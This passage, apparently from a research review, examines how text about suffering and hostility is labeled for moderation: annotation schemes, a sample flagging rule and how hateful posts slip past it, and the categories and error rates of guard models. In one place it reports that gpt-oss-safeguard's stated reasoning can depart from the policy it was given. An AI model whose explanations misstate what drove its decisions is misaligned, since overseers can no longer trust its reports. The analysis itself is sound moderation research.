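The dataset has 1,838 texts from eight sources, including Reddit posts, comments from *The New York Times*, tweets about a French election and posts from forums hostile to feminism. Three language-processing experts marked 13,893 targets in these texts, 9,403 of them characters and 4,490 topics. Four temporary workers then scored the targets with sliders over eight weeks, each working about 20 hours a week. That is roughly 20 minutes of paid time per text, including group discussions of hard cases. A pretraining collection is too large to label by hand at that rate, so the method depends on training a model to do it.

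The agreement figures are impressive for such a subjective task, but Friedman and colleagues calculated them after removing scores that did not follow the instructions. They had also reviewed the scores that differed most between annotators, such as those on opposite sides of zero, and could discard them. Some of these differences were probably mistakes with the slider, but others may have been real disagreements about sentences like D, where one reader sees pity and another sees contempt.

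The test texts came from the same filtered data, so the model's R² of 0.85 describes its performance on targets whose labels were fairly clear. Other researchers cannot check how much the filtering affected this result, because data rights attached to US defence funding prevent the team from sharing the human scores.

#### What models learned from them

The best scoring model was a version of DeBERTa, a language model far smaller than today's chatbots. The team improved it by copying training examples and swapping the names in them, for example replacing "Russia" with "Nigeria", while keeping the scores the same. This taught the model to rely more on what the author wrote about a target and less on the target's name. Without such examples, a model trained on posts that condemn soldiers might treat the word "soldiers" as a sign of opposition. R² for harmful–helpful rose from 0.45 to 0.57,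 while the other two dimensions improved by only 0.01 each.

The team also gave GPT-4o ten worked examples and had it score oppose–advocate, the only dimension they tried it on. It reached an R² of 0.39, compared with 0.75 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the full set of examples. Ten examples may be too few to learn how these annotators used their sliders, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so the result is weak evidence of what current language models could do with detailed instructions.

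The scores in the table also apply only when the system already has the right targets, which a separate model has to find first. That model's F1 score, counting only exact matches, was about 0.96 for characters but only 0.74 for topics. If it missed "her" in sentence B, the system would have no target for the writer's sympathy.

#### Whose suffering a model represents

A classifier can learn to separate targets more easily if its underlying language model already distinguishes them internally. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, provide some evidence that models do this in conversations. For each of 25 open models, they took the internal numbers the model produced for sentences about pain and subtracted the average for sentences about fear, anger and other things to get a "pain direction". They then measured how far 420 short conversations moved each model along its pain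 direction.

Conversations in which a user insulted or mistreated the model scored an average of 0.43 standard deviations above the overall mean. Those in which the user described their own suffering scored 0.60 below it, lower than neutral chat. Scores on the directions for fear and negative emotion were higher for the user's suffering than for mistreatment of the model. The models' internal numbers therefore contain information about both who is being hurt and how unpleasant the subject is. A classifier that used only the negative emotion direction would give a high score to a grieving user.

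Wording explains only part of the difference. Changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot", so that users insulted themselves, cut the pain scores' rise above neutral by about half. But the experiment compared only the two parties to a conversation, not third parties such as the mother in the village. The direction may also track whoever is about to speak next, whether or not that is the model. Presenting the conversations as dialogue between two characters in a book typically shrank the gap to about a fifth of its size, so the finding may help little with fiction.

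### Labeling the five sentences

Here is how a careful annotator might label the main people in sentences A to E on the three dimensions.

| Sentence | Target | Author's attitude | Harmful or helpful | Victimized or aided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The soldiers | Neutral | Harmful | Neutral |
| A | The mother and her sons | Neutral | Neutral | Victimized |
| B | The mother | Advocated | Neutral | Victimized |
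| C | The men who did this | Opposed | Harmful | Neutral |
| D | The mother | Neutral | Harmful | Neutral |
| D | Her daughter | Neutral | Neutral | Victimized |
| E | Women like her | Opposed | Neutral | Neutral |

All five sentences had the same polarity label, but they differ on these labels. A and D both contain one harmful party and one victim, and differ only in who fills each role. The mother is a victim in A and the harmful party in D. The "neutral" attitude in D is a compromise because the annotators' sliders started at "Not Present", which counts as 0, so a writer with no attitude gets the same score as one whose attitude is unclear.

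E is the only sentence whose author opposes people without describing them as harmful, so a simple rule can pick it out. Let *a*(*t*) be the author's attitude toward a target *t*, and let *h*(*t*) be how helpful the author considers that target. Flag a text if, for any person or group *t* other than the author:

*a*(*t*) ≤ −0.15 and *h*(*t*) > −0.15

Friedman and colleagues use the cutoff of 0.15 to turn scores into categories, but they do not propose this rule. A and B pass because their authors oppose nobody, and D also passes if its author's attitude is neutral. C passes because the men did something harmful. The rule does not count the author as a target, so someone who writes "I hate myself" is not flagged for hostility.

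The rule works on these sentences because it was written to fit them, and a real model would apply it less accurately. The best model's typical error on oppose–advocate was 0.20, above the cutoff. If errors for neutral targets followed a bell curve of that width, about 23% of those targets would wrongly count as opposed. The true share is probably much lower, since many of the model's predictions for neutral targets were close to zero. But texts in the dataset had about five characters each, and one bad score is enough for the rule to flag a text. If each character had an independent 2% chance of causing a false flag, a text with five characters would have almost a 10% chance of being wrongly flagged.

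A website could use a stricter cutoff to catch only strong hostility. It would still have difficulty telling C from E, because the distinction depends on the harmful–helpful score, which the model predicted least well.

### Where the rule fails

#### Justified anger and false accusations

Suppose someone reads a news story about the village and comments, "Cowards, every one of them." The comment opposes the soldiers but does not mention what they did, so the rule flags it. C goes unflagged only because it includes the words "who did this". A system that read the news story together with the comment could avoid this mistake.

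The opposite mistake, letting hateful text through, is harder to fix. "Women are ruining our lives" opposes women and describes them as harmful, so it gets the same labels as C and passes. Anyone can get past the rule by accusing the people they hate of causing harm.

Friedman and colleagues found this pattern when they ran their system on 3,718 posts from the "manosphere", a group of online forums hostile to feminism. These posts presented "me" or "us" as victims, and opposed "them", more often than any of four collections of tweets did. In half of the 40 most common pairings of a harmful party and a victim in the same post, the victim was "me" or "us". The harmful parties in the 40 pairings included "foid", a dehumanizing word for women. The rule would let many such posts through.

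Some of the unhappiness in these forums may be sincere. The posts were much more negative about "life" than other collections were, with phrases such as "I hate my life". The rule would not flag that phrase, because life is not a person or group. But a miserable man can still hate women, and his misery does not make his accusation against them true.

Removing the exception for harmful targets would cause a different problem. Among the five collections, tweets about the #MeToo movement most often described women as victims and men as harmful. A rule that flagged all opposition to harmful people would remove many women's accounts of men who had assaulted them. In both cases, the labels record whom an author blames but cannot show who is right.

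A further label could record whether the author blames particular people or a whole group. For example, "the men who did this" refers only to the culprits, while "women" refers to all women. The text often shows this difference, so annotators might well agree on the label. However, a classifier that treated only group blame as harmful would miss a false accusation against one person, and it would flag a survivor who wrote in anger that all men are dangerous.

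#### Approval of harm and blame for victims

The rule also misses statements that approve of the killing, such as "The soldiers did what they had to do", because they express no opposition to anyone. Friedman and colleagues look for such approval with a combined label, "Advocate Harm", for targets that the author both defends and considers harmful. The label was significantly more common in the manosphere posts and in a collection of hate speech than in the other collections, and it often applied to threats.

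Adding this label to the rule would catch the soldiers' supporters. It would also flag a friend who wrote, "She lied to her daughter, and I love her anyway," because the friend is also defending someone who did something harmful, so the labels are the same. The filter would then remove empathy for a flawed person, even though it was built to protect empathy.

The label also works less well for acts than for people. E's author wants women "to lose their children". An annotator could mark this as an advocated topic but could not score it as harmful, because annotators scored topics only on the oppose–advocate scale. The system still produces harmful–helpful scores for topics, such as "do this" in the question about the children, although it had no human scores of that kind to learn from.

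Detecting victim-blaming requires another combination of labels. "If she had been home, the boys would have got out" treats the mother as partly responsible, so an annotator might mark her as harmful. The original rule lets the sentence pass. Friedman and colleagues suggest that labeling a target as victimized and also as opposed or harmful may be a sign of blame shifted onto the victim. A site that flagged this combination could catch the sentence when the rest of the comment described the mother's loss.

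However, the same combination appears in any honest story about a victim with faults. A memoir that contains both A and D describes the mother as victimized in one sentence and harmful in the next. Her faults do not excuse the soldiers, and the memoir may never suggest that they do. A label could distinguish the memoir from victim-blaming only if it recorded whether the author uses her faults to explain or excuse what happened to her, and none of the three dimensions records this.

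#### Irony

The comment "What brave men, to burn two little boys" praises the soldiers if read literally, but most people would see that the writer despises them. An annotator who understood the irony would mark the soldiers as opposed and harmful. A model that missed it would mark them as advocated and harmful, which looks like approval of the killing. The comment could therefore pass or be flagged depending on whether the model detected the irony.

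Some irony depends on facts outside the text. "Mother of the year" could be sincere praise for a woman who raised two sons during a war, or mockery of one who drank at their funeral. Sheng and colleagues gave annotators labeling sentiment a separate category for sarcasm and mockery. With that label, a moderator knows not to trust the literal meaning, but can't tell whether the mockery is aimed at the killers or the victim.

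#### Fiction

Friedman and colleagues developed their labels using posts and comments, where writers usually express their own attitudes. Labels for fiction would need another field to record who holds the attitude, since the neighbour who says E at the funeral may not be expressing the novelist's view.

Connotation frames come closer to this than Directed Social Regard does, because they separate the writer's view of two people from those people's attitudes toward each other. In "The neighbour insulted the mother", the neighbour can be hostile while the writer sides with the mother. But each frame describes only a single verb. An annotator labelling one scene could record that the neighbour opposes the mother and that she is a victim, and would often have to leave the writer's attitude blank.

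## Labels defined by written policy

Labels for each target show whom a writer opposes, but a website still has to decide which attitudes justify removing a text. A written policy states in advance what counts as a violation. Annotators or a language model then check each text against the policy, and they need to judge the writer's feelings only if a rule depends on them.

### One policy applied to three sentences

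Suppose a website where people discuss the burned village adopts this invented policy:

1. A comment violates the policy if it says that someone deserves or ought to suffer death, injury or the loss of a family member.
2. A comment violates the policy if it praises or excuses violence against people.
3. A comment may describe violence, report bad conduct, mourn, call for lawful punishment, or repeat someone else's violation in order to report or criticise it.
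4. If the text does not show whether rule 1 or rule 2 applies, a moderator decides.

An annotator who reads sentence A ("The soldiers burned the village and her two sons died in the fire") first checks whether it breaks a rule. It does not break rule 1, because it does not say that the boys deserved to die, or rule 2, because it neither praises nor excuses the soldiers. Rule 3 allows descriptions of violence, so the annotator records "allowed, rule 3".

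In sentence D, the mother drinks through the funeral and lies to her daughter. The sentence contains no wish for her to be harmed and no excuse for violence, and rule 3 allows reports of bad conduct, so D stays up too. The annotator does not have to guess whether the writer pities or despises the mother, but the drawback is that D stays up even if the writer does despise her.

Sentence E says that women like her "deserve to lose their children", which breaks rule 1. The annotator then checks rule 3, but nothing in E suggests the writer is repeating the words to criticise them, so the website removes it. If a mourner quoted E to complain about the neighbour who said it, the website would keep the post under rule 3.

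The policy also removes "Those soldiers should burn the way the boys did," because rule 1 protects soldiers as well as mothers. A reader who thinks this is unfair can point to rule 1 and propose a change, which is much harder with a toxicity score. The comment "If she had been home, the boys would have got out" might excuse the killing, so it goes to a moderator under rule 4.

A written policy can still define harm badly. Zhang and colleagues built a filter that follows written definitions, one of which counts despair as harmful. But a user can add or remove a category with as little as one definition or example, without retraining the model, so a bad definition is quick to fix.

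### Personal judgments and shared rules

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own judgments, as they would in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, they all apply one rule, whether or not they agree with it. Many projects choose neither, so their labels reflect neither the range of opinion nor a consistent rule.

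To compare the methods, the researchers split 60 people into three groups of 20 and had them all label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. They asked the first group, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" They asked the second group whether each post met the criteria for hate speech and gave them detailed guidelines. They asked the third group the same question as the second but gave them only a short definition.

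| What annotators used | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal judgment | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the first group, annotators chose one label much more often than the other, so they would agree about 67% of the time by chance. Their actual agreement of 73.9% is only slightly better.

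The short definition did no better than personal opinion. Annotators who get a definition of only a sentence or two, such as Perspective's public definition of toxicity, may therefore still be reporting their own reactions, even though the dataset appears to follow a rule.

Careful annotators would agree just as well on guidelines that called every description of a killing a violation, and they would remove sentence A.

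Prescriptive annotation is better for training a filter to separate empathy from hostility, because the developer can write the difference into the guidelines and correct annotators who miss it. With descriptive annotation, one person could mark sentence B harmful because it upset them and another could mark it harmless, and neither would be wrong. A filter trained on their labels would then partly reflect how easily mourning upsets each annotator.

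Prescriptive annotation doesn't record how people's reactions vary. Suppose people who have lost children find D cruel and most other people do not. If the guidelines allow D, this difference won't appear in the labels. Descriptive annotation can preserve it, but only if the developer recruits enough people and keeps each person's answer instead of taking a majority vote. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators for each text. A developer could do this for a small sample and use the disagreements to decide what the guidelines need to cover.

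Guidelines can also leave out minority views if the people who hold those views don't help write the guidelines. But the guidelines are visible, so others can challenge them, and changing the wording can help. When Lee and colleagues reworded a platform's guideline, users silenced fewer disclosures of racism.

According to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), annotators in prescriptive projects usually do not record which guideline led them to each label. Recording the guideline would make a policy much easier to revise. For example, if the website decided to allow violent wishes against soldiers, it could recheck only the comments it had removed under rule 1.

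### What guard models count as a violation

Guard models apply written categories of harm, and the wording of those categories differs in ways that matter for text about suffering. OpenAI's free moderation model for developers, omni-moderation, has thirteen categories. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists fourteen for Llama Guard 4. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team with nine categories.

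| Guard model | Violence | Harassment and hate | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| omni-moderation | Content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury" | Harassing language "towards any target"; hate toward protected groups | Content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" it |
| Llama Guard 4 | Content that "enables, encourages, or excuses" violent crimes | Hate toward people with protected characteristics; no general harassment category | Content that "enables, encourages, or excuses" it |
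| Qwen3Guard | Instructions for violence; "also includes depictions of violence" | Hate speech, harassment, insults and threats, as "unethical acts" | "Advocating, directly encouraging, or detailing methods" |

Read literally, OpenAI's and Qwen's definitions of violence both cover sentence A, because it depicts two deaths. Llama Guard's definition does not, because A neither helps nor excuses the soldiers. Sentence E fits OpenAI's harassment category and Qwen's "unethical acts", but Llama Guard's hate category covers it only if "women like her" counts as an attack on women, which it may not if the phrase means mothers who drink.

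D should pass all three under most readings. However, Qwen's category begins with "any immoral or unethical content or acts", and lying to a grieving daughter is arguably an unethical act. An annotator would probably see that the category is about abusive text, but the wording does not distinguish an author's misconduct from a character's.

These are readings of the definitions, and a model may behave differently. They still show that a developer cannot choose a guard model just by checking that it has a category called "violence".

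#### Accounts of abuse

Whether a survivor's account of rape counts as harmful depends on the policy's wording. OpenAI's sexual category covers content "meant to arouse sexual excitement", which excludes most testimony, although the violence category could still apply. Llama Guard's category for sex crimes covers text that enables, encourages or excuses them. Qwen's sexual category includes descriptions of illegal or unethical sexual acts, such as rape, so it could cover the survivor's account.

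Llama Guard's policy is stricter about children. Its child exploitation category includes depictions of sexual abuse, with no stated exception for adults who describe abuse from their own childhood. There are strong reasons for a strict rule, but a service for survivors would need to consider how it affects their messages.

If the mother wrote that she had wanted to die and phoned her sister, Llama Guard's and Qwen3Guard's self-harm definitions would not cover her post. OpenAI has a separate category for people who say they are harming themselves or intend to, which could cover her post if she still wanted to die.

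#### Fiction

None of the three sets of categories makes a general exception for fiction. OpenAI's documentation uses a frame from a war film as its example, and the model gives the frame a violence score above 0.8. That score is correct if it measures whether the frame shows violence, but it doesn't mean that the film approves of violence or should be removed.

OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, "not as an automatic blocking decision". It also warns that a chatbot's refusal can be flagged for discussing harmful content. But the same documentation describes a positive category result as a violation, so a hurried developer could easily block everything the model flags.

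Meta lets operators rewrite Llama Guard's category descriptions, which is worth doing because Meta's own wording varies. The model card, as reproduced in Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, uses "endorse" where another Meta page uses "excuse". If someone comments on a killing with "The soldiers did what they had to do", the comment clearly excuses the killing, but people could disagree about whether it endorses the killing.

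### Policies that the operator writes

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, classifies text using a policy supplied by the operator instead of fixed categories. The model reasons about how the policy applies to each text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it when a subject is too nuanced for smaller classifiers, or when developers have too few examples to train one. Testimony meets the second condition, since few websites have thousands of labeled memoirs.

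OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends that a policy contain instructions, definitions, criteria for violating and safe text, and short examples close to the boundary between the two. It advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", which make it unclear when a rule applies. Early testing suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best. The invented policy above is shorter and would be better with examples such as C, in which the writer calls the soldiers cowards but asks only for prison.

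The guide includes a sample policy on activities that are dangerous for teenagers. It allows safety advice and news reports "without replicable detail", and it prohibits text that glorifies an activity or teaches someone how to do it. A story can break the policy if it describes an activity in enough detail to serve as instructions. A similar policy on violence could allow a novel to describe a fire and a funeral at length.

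A sample policy on spam uses two labels, one for whether the text contains spam and another for whether the user is asking for spam. Separate labels would also help with fiction, because a single label would have to merge the two answers. If a novelist asks an assistant to continue a story about a burned village, one label could record that the passage depicts violence and the other that the novelist is not asking for help committing it.

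The guide suggests asking the model to name the rule it applied and briefly explain why, which makes its decisions easier to check. But the explanation can be wrong. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the model's reasoning can include content that does not reflect the policy it was given.

### How accurately guard models apply their policies

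According to Llama Guard 4's model card, the model catches 69% of unsafe English answers from AI systems and wrongly flags 11% of safe ones. If these rates held and 1% of answers were unsafe, only about 6% of the answers it flagged would be unsafe. In seven other languages, it wrongly flagged 3% of safe answers but caught only 43% of unsafe ones.

Meta calculated these figures on its own test set and averaged them over thirteen categories, so the rate for harmless accounts of violence could be much higher or lower than 11%. OpenAI's published results for omni-moderation and gpt-oss-safeguard do not include false positive rates. The best evidence about harmless text on painful subjects is still the comparison in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, which does not give a false positive rate either.

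Even a false positive rate for testimony could be misleading if the test labeled texts according to the guard model's own policy. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the model a score of 0.875 for violence, on a measure of how well it ranks violating texts above others, where 1 is perfect. Under OpenAI's definition, flagging sentence A is correct and would raise that score. A useful test would also ask people whether each text should stay up, and count the harmless texts that violate the policy.

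Applying several policies at once is hard for current guard models. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard by giving it multiple policies and counting an answer as correct only if every label was right. The larger version succeeded on 46.3% of texts and a bigger internal model on 52.2%. This measure is demanding because errors add up across policies. With ten policies, for example, a model that applied each policy correctly to 92.6% of texts would get all ten right on about 46%, if its mistakes were independent.

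On one older test set, gpt-oss-safeguard's F1 score was 82.9%. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than a model reasoning from a policy. The two approaches can be combined, since an accurate policy-reading model or careful annotators could produce those labels.

A policy on hate speech should also explain the difference between using hateful words and mentioning them, because explaining it reduced GPT-4's wrongful flags in a test by Gligorić and colleagues.

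#### Qwen3Guard's middle level

Qwen3Guard labels a text safe, unsafe or "controversial". A text is controversial if its harmfulness depends on the context or if different applications might disagree about it. Operators can treat controversial texts as unsafe in strict mode or as safe in loose mode. The label seems well suited to a memoir with graphic content, which a novelist's writing tool should accept but a children's website might not.

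Few texts in the Qwen team's human-labeled or synthetic data were marked controversial, so the team used models to find more. They split the training data in half and trained models on each half with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, which made some models stricter than others. Each model then labeled the half it wasn't trained on. If the strict and loose models disagreed about a text, the team labeled it controversial.

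This method finds texts near the boundary between the models' "safe" and "unsafe" labels. It would miss a memoir that both models labeled unsafe with high confidence because it depicts violence, even if most people would publish it.

The test results show how much depends on where a developer draws the line. These are F1 scores for the largest version on three sets of users' requests:

| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
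|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| OpenAI moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |

The report's average of 90.0 over seven English test sets uses the better mode's score on each set. An operator who used one mode for every set would average about 86 with either. The middle level therefore helps most when the operator already knows how strict its rules are.

### Warnings for readers

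Some labels mark a text as one that may be painful to read without marking it as a violation. On Archive of Our Own, a fan fiction website, authors can warn readers that a story contains death or abuse. The story stays up, and readers decide whether to open it.

In *Trigger Warning Assignment as a Multi-Label Document Classification Problem*, Wiegmann, Wolska and colleagues (2023) tried to assign trigger warnings automatically. A text can need such a warning even if nobody meant any harm by it. They combined guidelines from eight universities into 36 warnings and matched these to the tags that writers had given their texts. Twenty-nine of the warnings are specific, such as death, kidnapping, suicide, racism and miscarriage. The other seven are broad groups for everything else: aggression, abuse, discrimination, mental health, sexual content, medical subjects and pregnancy.

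The researchers trained several classifiers on about 1.1 million stories. The best one had an overall F1 score of 0.52 with all 36 warnings and 0.66 with only the seven groups. With 36 warnings, 72% of the warnings it assigned were right, but it found only 40% of those that authors had used. Missing a warning is the worse mistake here because it can cause distress, while an unnecessary warning does a reader little harm.

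These overall scores look better because common warnings count for more in them. The classifiers scored about 0.88 for pornography but between 0 and 0.2 for many rare warnings, often those about discrimination. When each of the 36 warnings counted equally, the best F1 score was 0.30. A single warning can be much easier to detect. In *Trigger Warnings*, Wolska, Wiegmann and Schröder (2023) reached scores between 0.8 and 0.9 for violence alone. All these classifiers are old, so current language models might do better.

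People also disagree about which passages need a warning. For *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?* (Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues, 2024), three annotators judged each of 4,135 short passages from fan fiction. Their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.35. For death, all three wanted a warning on 33% of passages, none did on 31%, and they disagreed on the rest, more than a third.

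Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because the annotators had to imagine a vulnerable reader, and readers differ. The definition of a death warning included "descriptions of grief", so both sentence A and sentence B could get one. Flagging B would be a mistake in a harm filter, but a death warning only lets someone who has recently lost a child avoid reading it.

A death warning doesn't show whether a text is hostile, so a website would still need a separate label for violations. It could put a death warning on A and leave it up, and remove E for breaking rule 1. The warning should not later become a reason for deletion, because dropping every story with a death warning from a developer's training data would have the same effect as a crude harm filter.

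### Abuse of exceptions

Exceptions for testimony, quotation and fiction can also exempt harmful text. CyberWell, a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, warns in its comment *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* that harmful content can look benign without enough context.

One reply is to judge a text by what it enables. Under this rule, a story that works as a set of instructions is still labeled harmful, while a memoir that describes a massacre is not, because it doesn't teach anyone how to commit one. The rule handles dangerous instructions well but contempt poorly, since E is cruel but enables nothing. For text like E, the label has to depend on whether the writer is wishing harm on someone or excusing it.

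Severity levels allow responses between publishing a text normally and deleting it. The sample spam policy in OpenAI's guide has several levels, and an unclear case drops by one pending clarification. A website could put a warning over a doubtful post or stop recommending it. Reduced visibility is still a penalty, though, and a witness whose post is affected may not know about it.

Human moderators can also review unclear cases. CyberWell suggests that language models could free moderators for the more complex cases, but someone has to identify those cases first. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine language models on texts chosen to be hard to judge. The models changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts when the researchers repeated a request or altered it trivially. Agreement among several models was the best inexpensive way to predict which verdicts were unstable, so a website could send a post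 to a moderator when its models disagree. This method would miss posts that all the models misjudge in the same way.

Human review is expensive. If 3% of 100,000 daily comments were unclear, moderators would have to read 3,000 a day, about a quarter of the number *The New York Times* was handling when it first tried Perspective. The moderators would also need the written policy, because users of neighbourhood networks acted against disclosures of racism more often than against other negative posts.
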